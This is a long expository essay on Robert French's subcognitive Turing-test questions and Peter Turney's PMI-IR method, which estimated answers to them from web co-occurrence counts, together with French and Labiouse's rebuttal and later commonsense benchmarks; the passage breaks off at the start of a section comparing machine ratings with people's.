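# Subcognitive knowledge in human writing: what word co-occurrence reveals about common sense

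## Subcognitive questions and how word counts measure association

Subcognitive knowledge is the everyday associations that people draw on without noticing and rarely put into words. The cognitive scientist Robert French introduced the term in an argument about whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. French's *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) includes questions about how good a name "Flugly" would be for a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star, and how well dry leaves rate as hiding places or radios as musical instruments. French's *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) adds a question about how nice a hospital corridor smells on a scale from 1 to 10. Most adults who share a culture can answer such questions at once and largely agree, but hardly any could say where they learned the answers.

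French thought that answers to subcognitive questions came from living a human life in a human body, so a machine without such a life would answer in ways that revealed it. The computer scientist Peter Turney disagreed, arguing in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) that a computer could produce human-like answers by counting how often people write particular words near each other.

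### French's argument

In the Turing Test, which is based on a parlour game described in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. If the interrogator cannot do so reliably, the machine counts as intelligent.

French accepted that a machine that passed the Turing test would have to be intelligent, but he disputed Turing's forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly. French held that no machine would pass unless it had experienced the world as people do. He granted that someone might in theory build a machine that falls off bicycles and tastes strawberries, but assumed that nobody would do so in the foreseeable future. He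 also assumed that the interrogator and both candidates belong to the same culture, or at least that the machine is trying to pass as a member of it.

Before the test, the interrogator draws up a list of questions, puts them to a group of people from that culture and averages their answers. French suggested fifty to a hundred items for his rating questions. During the test she asks both candidates the same questions and names as the human whichever candidate's answers lie closer to the averages. An earlier version, in French's *Subcognitive Probing* (1988), used a single assistant instead of a group, so a human candidate could in principle lose because the assistant had odd tastes. By 2000 French was asking for a large random sample, and he called the result the "human subcognitive profile". The length of the list matters as much as the size of the sample, because a machine might guess right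 once or twice, as French concedes in *The Turing Test* (2000), but it would have to keep doing so until its whole set of answers resembled the human one.

French called a question subcognitive if it reveals unconscious mental structure, meaning the network of overlapping associations formed by experience. His most direct way of probing that network was associative priming. In a lexical decision task, a person sees a string of letters and decides as fast as possible whether it is a word. People recognise "butter" sooner after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog" or a nonsense string. The interrogator would time her polled group on many such pairs and then give both candidates the same task. The evidence is a pattern of small differences in speed, so nobody has to give an opinion.

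Questions about invented names test the same web of associations by asking for judgments. French asked people to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, for a computer company, and for big air-filled bags that people strap to their feet to walk on water. He explains the reactions by the words that each part of the name brings to mind. "Flug" evokes "flub", "thug", "ugly" and "ugh", and "blogs" evokes "blob" and "bog", so the name is terrible for the cereal but plausible for the bags. "Flugly" begins the same way but also evokes "snugly" and "cuddly". Although it contains "ugly", on a child's toy the word suggests the Ugly Duckling, so the name suits a teddy bear but not a film star.

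French's remaining type of question, which Douglas Hofstadter suggested to him, uses only ordinary words and asks people to rate Xs as Ys. French rated dry leaves as hiding places at perhaps 4 out of 10, and radios as musical instruments at 3 or 4, since radios make sounds, people listen to them, and the composer John Cage once wrote a piece for performers who manipulate them. His list also included purses as weapons, jackets as blankets, banana splits as medicine and grand pianos as wheelbarrows.

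French argued that a programmer couldn't simply put the answers in, partly because there would be too many. Every concept has some strength of association with every other, and he saw no way to work those strengths out in advance. They also depend on the order in which people do things. "Breaking the eggs" leads to "putting the mixture in the oven" and not the reverse, because people bake cakes in that order, and a programmer would have to set the strengths for every such sequence in human life. A programmer could poll people, as the interrogator does, and type in the results, but the interrogator can always make up another word. The machine would need the associations themselves, close to the human ones "both in degree and in kind", to work out a reaction to a word it had never encountered.

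That seems right, and it is a good argument against programming the answers in by hand. French then concluded that the machine must have lived as people do, which assumes that experience and hand-programming are the only ways to acquire the associations. A machine might instead learn them from a record left by people with the relevant experience. French's 1990 paper offers no argument against that possibility, and Turney's reply depends on it.

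### Could the interrogator leave such questions out?

French expected critics to call the questions unfair and ask for a ban, so his paper answers each objection with another kind of question. If a critic rejects priming because it has nothing to do with intelligence, the interrogator can ask about invented names, which look like a test of judgment. If the critic dislikes nonsense words, the interrogator can use "rate Xs as Ys", where every word is familiar. Other questions could ask how funny a joke is, how beautiful a line of poetry is, or how well a slogan suits a product. Turing's own interrogator questions a candidate about a turn of phrase in a Shakespeare sonnet. All of these look like ordinary intelligent conversation, but on French's account they draw on the same unconscious associations.

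An effective ban on subcognitive questions would leave only questions such as "What is the capital of France?", which nobody would consider a test of intelligence. More fundamentally, French argued that any such test must examine how people categorize things and draw analogies, and that these abilities already depend on loose overlaps between concepts. For example, shoes may begin to look like food to someone who has eaten nothing for ten days. He therefore held that cognitive and subcognitive questions cannot be separated.

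The argument makes it very plausible that some associative knowledge enters almost any open conversation, but it does less to show that an interrogator will identify the machine by it. French's method needs a long list, a poll taken beforehand and a statistical comparison, and a casual interrogator has none of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* includes the reply that few interrogators other than experts would think of French's strategy.

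### Jacquette's objection, and a better one

In *Who's Afraid of the Turing Test*, the philosopher Dale Jacquette (1993) argued that French had made a logical mistake. According to Jacquette, Turing offered his test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, meaning that anything that passes is intelligent. French's criticism works only if the test is also a necessary condition, meaning that anything that fails is not intelligent. Turing never claimed this, so the possibility that an intelligent machine might fail is not an objection to his view.

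French's own text does not support this. In his parable, seagulls are the only flying animals known on an island, and two philosophers there agree to certify as flying anything they cannot distinguish from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail, but the philosophers conclude nothing from this, because "failing the Test proves nothing". French wrote that line three years before Jacquette's paper, so he already understood the distinction. He meant that a test only a Nordic seagull can pass does not help anyone build aircraft. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), in *Turing Test*, also read him as saying that human associations are necessary for passing the test but not for intelligence. Turing himself called it a very strong objection that a machine might think quite differently from a person, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the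 game well. French would reply that no machine will.

Jacquette's other objection is stronger. French's claim that the Turing Test is too narrow assumes that there could be intelligent machines that would fail it, and Jacquette called that assumption empirically unwarranted. French did rely on analogies here, comparing the case to aircraft and to the gradation of intelligence from spiders through dogs to people. But even if Jacquette is right, his objection concerns only the worth of the Turing Test. Neither it nor his charge of a logical slip settles whether a machine could acquire the associations without a human life.

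The Stanford Encyclopedia entry comes closer to it. Typed communication was meant to screen out irrelevant clues, so the interrogator may never get reliable reaction times, and if she does, the organisers could change the set-up to hide them. The ratings may also vary more than French supposed. At least one of the entry's writers finds "Flugly" a dreadful name for a teddy bear because it sounds like "fugly", a word used at the writers' old college. A grand piano's value as a wheelbarrow presumably depends on whether it has wheels. The objection that matters most for the dispute with Turney is that Turing expected people to build machines that learn. Children pick up these associations while learning to use language, and there seems to be no reason a learning machine couldn't do the same.

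### Association as a count

In the same year as French's paper, and for quite different purposes, Church and Hanks (1990) published a way to estimate association strengths from text in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. They wanted to replace the usual psychological procedure, in which researchers test a few thousand people on a few hundred words, because they considered it costly and unreliable. They proposed that a computer could use a large body of text to estimate the associations of tens of thousands of words. French had written that a machine had virtually no way to obtain such strengths except by living.

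The idea behind the method is older. Turney gives it in a phrase that he credits to the linguist J. R. Firth: "a word is characterized by the company it keeps". Two words co-occur when they appear in the same document or, on a stricter reading, within a few words of each other. Turney's narrower measure allowed a gap of up to ten words. A raw tally of co-occurrences is a poor guide, though, because very common words turn up next to everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing the tally with what chance would produce:

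$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of text windows (short stretches of text of fixed length) that contain the word $x$, $p(y)$ is the share that contain $y$, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contain both. If the two words occur independently, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. Each additional point of PMI means that the pair occurs twice as often relative to chance.

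Take some invented numbers. In 1,000,000 windows, "bread" occurs in 1,000, "butter" in 500, and both together in 50. If the two were independent, "butter" would turn up in one window in 2,000, and so in half a window out of the thousand that contain "bread". The real figure is a hundred times higher, and the logarithm of 100 to base 2 is about 6.6. The same "butter" with other partners shows what the measure does well and badly:

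| Partner of "butter" | Windows with the partner | Windows with both | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bread | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| the | 600,000 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| engine | 8,000 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| ramekin | 1 | 1 | 0.0005 | 11.0 |

"The" shares six times as many windows with "butter" as "bread" does, but its PMI is rightly about zero. "Engine" scores below zero because it appears near "butter" less often than chance predicts. "Ramekin" occurs only once in the collection, but because that one occurrence happens to be near "butter", it scores far higher than "bread". PMI is unreliable for rare words, which is one reason the size of the text collection matters so much. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of association. Turney notes that "big" may score as high with "small" as with "large", since opposites tend to appear together.

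### From counts to embeddings and language models

Many pairs of related words rarely appear near each other. "Croissant" and "margarine" may never share a window in a modest collection, although both appear near "breakfast", "bread" and "spread". A static word embedding makes use of these shared neighbours. Imagine a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, where each cell holds the association between two words. With 50,000 words, the table has 2.5 billion cells, most of them empty. An embedding program replaces each word's row with a list of perhaps 300 numbers. It adjusts these numbers until multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding the products gives roughly the association in the table. The lists are too short to reproduce every cell, so the program has to exploit regularities, and words with similar rows end up with similar lists. "Croissant" and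 "margarine" then come out as related even if they never appear together in the collection. The embedding is static because each word has one list whatever the context, so the animal "bat" and the cricket "bat" share the same 300 numbers.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the network slightly to make the word that the writer actually used more probable next time. Word order, negation and the topic of the previous paragraph all help with prediction, so training on billions of sentences rewards learning much more than which words occur near each other. The network also computes a new representation of each word from the words around it, so it can distinguish the two senses of "bat". Language models break unfamiliar words into fragments and can use the fragments to interpret "Flugly", whereas an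 embedding that stores whole words has no entry for it. A researcher can also put French's questions to a language model as he wrote them, whereas with counts or embeddings the researcher must first devise a formula that turns each question into numbers. Companies usually train chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers, so a chatbot's success is weaker evidence about what ordinary writing contains than the success of a model that has only predicted text.

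### Scoring a machine against people

French's interrogator had to run her own poll. Later researchers could often use norms, which are published average ratings or responses for a long list of words, such as how pleasant or dangerous people find each one. They usually compare a machine's numbers with the norms by correlation, a figure between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means the lists match perfectly in this way, and 0 means they show no such relation.

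Correlation is a more lenient test of a machine than French's rule. Suppose people rate the smell of fresh bread 9, the ocean 7 and a wet towel 3, while a machine gives 7, 5 and 1. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every answer is two points too low, and an interrogator looking for the closest match would notice. French compared a single human candidate with the average of many people, and any one person's ratings differ from the average on some questions. Under his rule, a machine that reproduced the averages exactly would beat that person and be judged the human. To pass, a machine would need to know what people generally think, which is different from resembling any one person.

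Disagreement among people also limits how well a predictor can do. If raters differ a great deal about a set of items, their average ratings depend partly on chance, which no method can predict. The noise ceiling is the best score a predictor could reach given that disagreement. Researchers often estimate it by splitting the raters into two groups and checking how well one group's averages predict the other's. A correlation of 0.6 is mediocre if the ceiling is 0.95 but close to perfect if the ceiling is 0.65. Without the ceiling, a low score could mean either that the method is weak or that people disagree about the question.

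Turney's remark that there is "a lot of subcognitive knowledge latent in human writing" divides into two claims. The first is that writing contains the associations, and the second is that a method as simple as counting neighbouring words can extract them. If counting gives human-like answers to a fair set of questions, both claims hold for those questions. If a language model succeeds where counting fails, that supports only the first claim. If counting fails and there is no better method to compare it with, the reason may be hard to find. For example, a count may find no link between dry leaves and hiding places because nobody thought the fact worth writing down, or because someone described it without using the words "leaves" or "hiding", as in "the children burrowed into the pile by the fence and kept quiet until their father gave up looking".

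## A search engine answers French's questions, and a rebuttal

Turney's program, PMI-IR, combines pointwise mutual information with information retrieval, the field concerned with finding documents. He sent queries to AltaVista, a search engine that indexed about 350 million English web pages, and counted the pages that matched, so he didn't have to collect his own body of text. He had written the program to recognise synonyms and then adapted it to French's questions.

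### From PMI to page counts

In a synonym question, the task is to pick which of several choices is closest in meaning to a problem word. In one of Turney's examples, the problem word is "levied" and the choices are "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated". PMI-IR calculates the PMI of each choice with the problem word and picks the choice with the highest value.

Only the ranking of the choices matters, so Turney could simplify the PMI formula. Taking a logarithm never changes the order of a set of numbers, so he dropped it. He also dropped $p(problem)$, the problem word's own frequency, since all the choices share one problem word and dividing them all by the same number changes nothing. That leaves

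$$\mathrm{score}(choice)=\frac{p(problem\ \&\ choice)}{p(choice)}=p(problem\mid choice)$$

which is the share of the pages containing the choice that also contain the problem word. Dropping $p(problem)$ is safe only while the problem word stays the same, and in some questions of French's type it doesn't.

For "levied", AltaVista returned these counts:

| Choice | Pages with the choice | Pages with "levied" close to it | Score |
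|---|---|---|---|
| imposed | 1,147,535 | 2,299 | 0.0020034 |
| believed | 2,246,982 | 80 | 0.0000356 |
| requested | 7,457,552 | 216 | 0.0000290 |
| correlated | 296,631 | 3 | 0.0000101 |

"Imposed" scores 56 times higher than the runner-up. "Requested" appears near "levied" on more pages than "believed" does, but it scores lower because it is a much more common word.

Turney tried four definitions of co-occurrence. In the loosest, two words co-occur if they are on the same page. A stricter version uses AltaVista's NEAR operator, which finds words within ten words of each other in either order. The next version also leaves out pages where either word is near "not", to keep opposites from scoring as high as synonyms. The strictest version adds a context word. One of his test sentences is about farmers who tap maple syrup from their trees. Out of context, "tap" looks closest to "knock" or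 "rap", but on pages that also mention syrup, "drain" is a better match. The program chose the context word by finding the word in the sentence most strongly associated with the problem word.

### Scores on synonym tests

In *Mining the Web for Synonyms*, Turney tested the program on 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL) and 50 from tests for students of English as a second language (ESL). Only the ESL questions include a sentence, so the program could use a context word only for those.

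| Definition of co-occurrence | TOEFL, correct of 80 | ESL, correct of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| On the same page | 50 | 24 |
| Within ten words | 58 | 31 |
| Within ten words, neither near "not" | 59 | 33 |
| The same, with a context word | – | 37 |

Guessing would get 20 of the TOEFL questions right on average, and applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6. Most of the program's improvement came from requiring the words to be close together. The rule about "not" gained one question on the TOEFL and two on the ESL test.

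Turney mainly compared his method with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an ancestor of the static word embedding. Landauer and Dumais had applied LSA to the same TOEFL questions in 1997. LSA starts from a table with a row for each of 61,000 words and a column for each of 30,473 encyclopedia articles. Singular value decomposition then reduces the table to about 300 numbers per word, and the program picks the choice whose numbers are most like those of the problem word. LSA scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4 percent. Without the reduction, it scored 36.8 percent.

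PMI-IR is simpler than LSA and did better, but Turney admitted that the comparison was hard to interpret. PMI-IR had far more text to draw on, and its best versions used ten-word neighbourhoods, while LSA used whole articles. When PMI-IR used whole pages, it got 50 right, about the same as LSA, so much of its lead probably came from the narrow window. Turney suspected that the larger quantity of text explained the rest.

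The test is also small, with only 80 questions. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main scholarly society for research on computers and language. Its list of results, *TOEFL Synonym Questions (State of the art)*, gives overlapping 95 percent confidence intervals of 62.7 to 83.0 percent for PMI-IR and 52.9 to 74.8 percent for LSA. The general method has held up well, though. Terra and Clarke reached 81 percent with PMI in 2003, and Bullinaria and Levy answered all 80 questions in 2012 with a more elaborate treatment of word counts, though ACL warns that researchers may have tuned some of the listed programs on these questions. On the ESL test, PMI-IR got 74 percent and Terra and Clarke got 80 percent. ACL's *ESL Synonym Questions (State of the art)* gives a confidence interval of 59.7 to 85.4 percent for PMI-IR.

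So by 2001 there was good evidence that word counts can find synonyms. Unlike questions about synonyms, though, French's questions have no answers in the dictionary.

### Turning French's questions into queries

PMI-IR could not turn a question about teddy bears into search queries, so Turney wrote the queries himself. He justified this by assuming that the machine could already imitate human cognition and lacked only the subcognitive part. On that assumption, he could translate the question and interpret the counts himself, as long as the strengths of association came from the search engine. French would not have accepted the assumption, because he held that the cognitive and the subcognitive cannot be separated.

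Turney saw a risk that he would keep adjusting a query until the answer looked right. He therefore allowed himself one try per question and fixed both the query and the conversion to a 1-to-10 scale before sending anything to AltaVista.

For "Flugly" he reasoned that people judge an invented name by familiar names with similar spelling. AltaVista accepted an asterisk for up to five unknown letters, but required at least three known ones before it, so the broadest pattern available was "Flu\*". The capital F was there to favour names. He then counted how often a word of that pattern came within ten words of "actress", "accountant" or "bear", on pages that also contained "glamorous", "movie" or "teddy" respectively. He left out "Hollywood" and "W.C. Fields" (the film comedian, in whose films French had imagined an accountant called Flugly) because he expected proper nouns to be too rare. For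 the bear the score was

$$p(\text{Flu*}\mid\text{bear})=\frac{\text{hits}((\text{bear NEAR Flu*})\ \text{AND teddy})}{\text{hits}(\text{bear AND teddy})}$$

French asked for ratings of banana peels, coconut shells and radios as musical instruments. Turney counted how often "musical instruments" appeared within ten words of each, without using a context word. In both sets of questions, he rated the lowest score 1 and the highest 10, and scaled the remaining score proportionally between them.

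| Item | Matching pages | Out of | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flugly, glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.000082 | 1 |
| Flugly, accountant in a W.C. Fields film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.00018 | 2 |
| Flugly, child's teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.00083 | 10 |
| Banana peels as musical instruments | 1 | 2,998 | 0.00033 | 1 |
| Radios as musical instruments | 1,253 | 1,006,207 | 0.0012 | 4 |
| Coconut shells as musical instruments | 5 | 1,880 | 0.0027 | 10 |

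The ratings for "Flugly" fall in the order French predicted, but he called it a good name for the accountant, and it scored only 2 out of 10 in that role.

The questions about smells needed a different treatment. Turney took them to ask whether a phrase is closer to "nice" or to "bad" on pages that mention smell, and he brought back the rule about "not" to exclude phrases such as "not nice". If $n$ is the share of a phrase's pages on which it stands near "nice", and $b$ the share on which it stands near "bad", the rating was

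$$1+9\times\frac{n}{n+b}$$

with a rating of 5 for any phrase that never appeared near either word.

| Smell | Pages with "nice" | Pages with "bad" | Out of | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly cut grass | 1 | 0 | 102 | 10 |
| Freshly baked bread | 8 | 0 | 848 | 10 |
| The ocean | 270 | 107 | 45,360 | 7 |
| A wet bath towel | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| A hospital corridor | 0 | 0 | 134 | 5 |

Turney's evidence that people agree with these ratings is an informal survey, and he doesn't say how many people he asked or give their answers. He reports that they disagreed somewhat on the exact ratings of the instruments but agreed on their order. He also cites a June 2001 letter in which French seemed to accept that the answers were human-like.

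### How many pages stand behind each rating

Some of these ratings are based on very few pages. Five pages had "coconut shells" close to "musical instruments", and by chance it might have been two or nine. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, gives a 95 percent interval of about 1.6 to 11.7 for an observed count of 5. Out of 1,880 pages, that means a score between 0.0009 and 0.0062, a range that includes the radios' 0.0012. If AltaVista had found two coconut pages instead of five, radios would have scored higher than coconut shells. The single page for banana peels is compatible with any score up to about 0.0019, so their last place is uncertain too. Web pages often contain text copied from other pages, so the counts are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

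The actress's rating was based on a single page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. The campaign featured a glamorous actress, and "Flu\*" matched the word "Fluid". Without that page, the actress would still have the lowest score and a rating of 1, but the accountant's rating would rise from 2 to 3.

The teddy bear's score rests on 421 pages and is far above the others. Turney only opened the pages behind small counts, so he doesn't list what these contain. I'd guess that many contain "Fluffy", which fits the pattern and is an obvious name for a toy bear. If so, the program got the right answer for a reason close to that of French, who thought "Flugly" suited a bear partly because it brings "fluffy" to mind. But the program would give the same answer for any name that starts with "Flu".

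For the smells, the "nice" and "bad" page counts are divided by the same total, which cancels out, so the rating depends only on the share of these pages that had "nice". For the ocean that share is 270 out of 377, which is enough to place the rating between about 7.0 and 7.9. For bread, all eight pages had "nice", which supports a rating of at least about 6.7. Cut grass had one page, and if its author had written "bad" instead of "nice", the rating would have been 1 instead of 10. The towel and the corridor got a 5 because Turney had chosen 5 as the default. Even the ocean's rating is only indirectly about smell, because the query required "smell" to be somewhere on the page but did not require "nice" to describe it.

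The rankings are some evidence, since a program that ordered three items at random would match the expected order one time in six, and would do so for both the names and the instruments one time in 36. Turney's one-try rule makes that figure more meaningful. But there are only two rankings, and the conversion guaranteed a 1 and a 10 in each, so only the ratings for the accountant and the radios could have shown how far apart the items are. French's interrogator would have asked fifty to a hundred questions and compared the answers with a proper poll.

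### Turney's replies to his colleagues

Turney's colleagues agreed that the answers seemed human-like, but they raised other objections, and his paper answers four of them.

One objection was that a computer with access to the whole web is not really disembodied. Turney replied that writing gives it indirect access to a vast amount of human experience, but not a body. This seems right. If reading counted as having a body, French's claim would be nearly empty, because any machine with a large enough library would be exempt from it. Turney's remark that subcognitive knowledge is latent in human writing comes from this reply.

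Another objection was that he should have asked many people and measured how far the program strayed from their average. He agreed that this would have been more persuasive, but argued that French had made a claim about what is possible, and that a few human-like answers are enough to cast doubt on it. He added that querying the web is a kind of survey of a large population. French's interrogator also compares candidates with a population average, but people write web pages for reasons that have little to do with rating smells.

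Colleagues also suspected that Turney's own associations had guided his choice of queries. He replied that he had adopted the one-try rule for this reason, that he was not conscious of any such influence, and that readers could inspect the queries themselves. This reply is weaker because subcognitive influences are by definition ones he would not notice. He also had real choices to make, including "teddy" instead of "child's" as the context word and a different formula for each of the three sets of questions. The rule kept him from correcting a bad query, but his associations could still have helped him choose a good one on the first try.

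The last objection was that some of the matching pages might be about French's papers, in which case the program would be finding the answers. Turney opened the pages in the cases with few matches, and none were about the papers. He found the milk advertisement during this check.

### Lawyers, ministers and mothers

French and the psychologist Christophe Labiouse replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001). They tested PMI-IR on new questions using AltaVista and concluded that it "simply does not work".

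They first asked for ratings of lawyers as each of thirteen things, including horses, stones, telephones, sharks, slimeballs and bastards (the published chart adds computers). Twenty-six undergraduates at Willamette University in Oregon gave high ratings to sharks, dogs, bastards and slimeballs, and low ones to birds, kangaroos and telephones. PMI-IR gave its lowest ratings to slimeballs (1.06) and bastards (1.15), about the same as kangaroos (1.17), and its highest to computers, cats and telephones, though "lawyers as children" scored higher still.

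They then took ten traditional Jewish first names and nine traditional Arab ones, and asked how good each would be for an Israeli minister and, separately, for a Palestinian minister. People would presumably give nearly opposite answers, but PMI-IR's two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.98. It rated Yasser almost as highly for an Israeli minister as for a Palestinian one, and rated Ariel the best of the nineteen names for both.

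French and Labiouse expected the complaint that they had picked a special case, so they chose another example further from the news. They used PMI-IR to rate ten common men's names and ten common women's names as names for a father, and then as names for a mother. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.99, and John ranked first in both. They didn't poll anyone about the names, but John is obviously a poor name for a mother.

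In a final test, PMI-IR sensibly rated men, women, boys and girls as more intelligent than flowers and walls. But it also rated cows as more intelligent than Americans, and dogs and dolphins as far more intelligent than cows, Americans or George Bush.

French and Labiouse also re-examined Turney's "Flugly" ratings. They found it strange that he had dropped "W.C. Fields" as too rare, since it got five times as many hits as "banana" or "bananas" and ten times as many as "coconut" or "coconuts". They argued that the comedian's name matters a great deal because people rate "Flugly" as an accountant's name by imagining Fields drawling it. And by cutting "Flugly" to "Flu\*", Turney had removed the "ugly", which is a large part of why the name is wrong for a film star. A name like Natalya Fluviana might suit an actress well, but the program would give it the same score.

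French and Labiouse explain PMI-IR's success on synonyms by writers' habit of avoiding repetition. Someone describing a blunder on a web page might call it a mistake in the next sentence and a slip in the one after, so synonyms end up close together. Turney had also observed that authors use synonyms to avoid boring their readers. French and Labiouse did not test the explanation, but it is plausible, and it means that a high score on a synonym test is little evidence that PMI-IR can answer French's questions, which involve pairs such as "radio" and "musical instrument" that writers don't use interchangeably.

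### Which failures come from the formula

French and Labiouse blamed all of these errors on co-occurrence itself. They wrote that PMI-IR has no experience of the world and no way of learning that mothers are female. Their results show that the version of PMI-IR that Turney described fails. It is less clear whether they show that word counts fail, because some of the errors look like products of the scoring formula.

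The lawyers are the best example. French and Labiouse do not print their queries, so this explanation is inferred from the pattern of results. In "radios as musical instruments", the word before "as" changes from item to item, and Turney's formula divides by the number of pages that contain it, so a common word gets no advantage. In "lawyers as slimeballs", the word before "as" is always "lawyers" and the word after it changes. Anyone who follows Turney's formula literally will divide every count by the number of pages that mention lawyers, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The frequency of "slimeballs" is now $p(problem)$, which Turney dropped because it was constant, but here it varies. The ranking therefore depends only on raw co-occurrence counts, which favor common words, a bias PMI was meant to correct.

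For example, suppose 2,000,000 pages mention lawyers, 400,000 mention telephones and 2,000 mention slimeballs, and that "lawyers" appears near "telephones" on 800 pages and near "slimeballs" on 40.

| Comparison | Pages close to "lawyers" | Divided by pages with "lawyers" | Divided by pages with the other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| telephones | 800 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| slimeballs | 40 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |

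Following the recipe literally gives "telephones" a score twenty times that of "slimeballs", but with the correct division "slimeballs" scores ten times as high as "telephones". The published results look like those of the literal recipe, with common words such as "children", "computers" and "telephones" at the top and rarer ones such as "slimeballs" and "robins" at the bottom.

Restoring the missing term would be easy but might overcorrect, because PMI exaggerates the associations of rare words. One remedy is to give less weight to co-occurrences that involve low-frequency words, which *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association* (Recchia and Nulty, 2017) tested as a way to improve PMI. The ratings can't be recomputed from the published figures, so it is unknown whether a corrected PMI-IR would have matched the 26 students.

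The scores for parents' names probably have the same flaw. If French and Labiouse copied the "Flugly" query, each name's score was the number of times it appeared near "father" or "mother" divided by a fixed total, so popular names would score high for both. That would explain why John, William and Mary all did well on both lists. But correcting for popularity might not be enough, because texts that mention a father usually mention a mother too. A better fix is to compare how strongly a name is associated with each word, which cancels out the name's popularity. Turney had already done this with "nice" and "bad", and Grand, Blank and colleagues later handled ratings between two opposites the same way.

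The ministers are a harder case. Ariel Sharon was prime minister of Israel in 2001, so "Ariel" was an excellent answer for the Israeli minister. But news reports about Sharon also mentioned Palestinians, and a count of which words appear near each other doesn't show whose minister he was. Any formula based on such counts has this problem. Counting how often the phrase "Israeli prime minister" comes directly before a name would work better, but someone would have to know to count that.

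Cows and Americans probably illustrate a different problem. People write that dolphins are clever because it is remarkable, but they have less reason to write that Americans are intelligent. A better calculation wouldn't fix this, because few people write the statement down.

French and Labiouse didn't test their strongest example, which is rating a banana split as medicine. It is a poor medicine, but people can rate it by recalling things like eating ice cream after having their tonsils out, or a mother buying a sundae to cheer up a disappointed child. Hardly any page mentions banana splits and medicine together, and a larger web would not help much. This is a serious objection to counting direct co-occurrences, but not yet to using text as evidence, since plenty of people have written about ice cream and tonsils.

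French and Labiouse also made two points that do not depend on any particular result. An interrogator who knew about PMI-IR could run it in advance and keep only the questions it got wrong. She could also ask questions that people answer by trying something out with their own fingers or arms, and French and Labiouse saw no way for a program like PMI-IR to answer these.

### Yes/no questions about common sense

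Another test inspired by the Turing Test would have given a program like PMI-IR a simpler task. Chris McKinstry's *Minimum Intelligent Signal Test* (1997) proposed asking only yes-or-no questions, from a fixed list whose answers are stable among ordinary people. A machine that guesses will score about 0.5. McKinstry counted a machine as intelligent if its score differed statistically from 0.5, and as having the intelligence of an average human if its score did not differ from an average human's. The test's appeal was that it measures the degree of intelligence instead of giving a pass or fail, and that a computer can mark it.

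The threshold for intelligence is very low, since a program that gets 51 percent of 10,000 items right differs from chance at the usual level of significance. Taken literally, the rule would also count a program as intelligent if it got every answer wrong, although such a program would have to know the answers.

McKinstry set out to collect a million items, and from 2000 to 2005 he ran MindPixel, a website where the public contributed them. Typical examples are "Are most cats furry?" and "Is pregnancy contagious?" Łupkowski and Jurowska (2019) recount in *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test as an Alternative to the Turing Test* that he also thought French's subcognitive questions would be a perfect model for items.

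Łupkowski and Jurowska argue that PMI-IR undermines McKinstry's assumption that such questions are easy for people and hard for machines. They cite Turney's synonym scores, his "Flugly" ratings, and the victory of IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They did not run PMI-IR on any yes/no items, so there is no score to compare with its 59 out of 80 on the TOEFL.

Turney's result probably would not carry over to yes/no questions. His method ranks alternatives against one another, and a yes/no question offers none, so someone would have to choose a cut-off above which the association counts as a yes. No cut-off would work for many of the 50 items that Łupkowski and Jurowska took from MindPixel. The two key words in "Are whales types of fish?" surely appear together often, but the answer is no. A count of neighbouring words would be the same for "Is wood harder than diamond?"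 and "Is diamond harder than wood?", though the answers differ. The method seems able to answer others, such as "Is pizza a food for humans?"

Łupkowski and Jurowska measured how people handle the test. They gave the 50 questions to 137 people, whose answers agreed closely. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.79. They told another 126 people that a computer program had produced the answers, and asked them to rate on a five-point scale how far they agreed with each one. Among these judges kappa was only 0.05. Some had started looking for exceptions, including one who objected to the answer that Napoleon is dead on the grounds that a roommate had a cat of that name.

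Part of that gap may come from the statistic. The judges saw the standard answers, nearly all of them correct, so most ratings probably fell at the "agree" end. Kappa is low when almost everyone gives the same rating to almost everything, and it counts "agree" versus "strongly agree" as a full disagreement. Still, the comments show that people will dispute an answer they would have given themselves, which is a reason to compare a machine's answers directly with people's answers instead of using judges.

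Later researchers have done that on a larger scale. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) uses yes/no judgments from 2,141 people, nearly all in the United States, whom Whiting and Watts had recruited online in September 2022. McKinstry's items each had one accepted answer, but this study records the proportion of people who agree with each claim. A machine can therefore be wrong by being too sure, for example by treating a claim that 60 percent of people accept like one that 98 percent accept.

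## Comparisons with people's ratings

Turney never ran a proper poll to compare with his program's answers, but other researchers have since made such comparisons many times. They ask a group of people to rate every item in a list, for example how dangerous each of 34 animals is, and average the ratings for each item. Then they derive a rating for each item from text, without using people's ratings, correlate the two lists, and compare the correlation with the noise ceiling.

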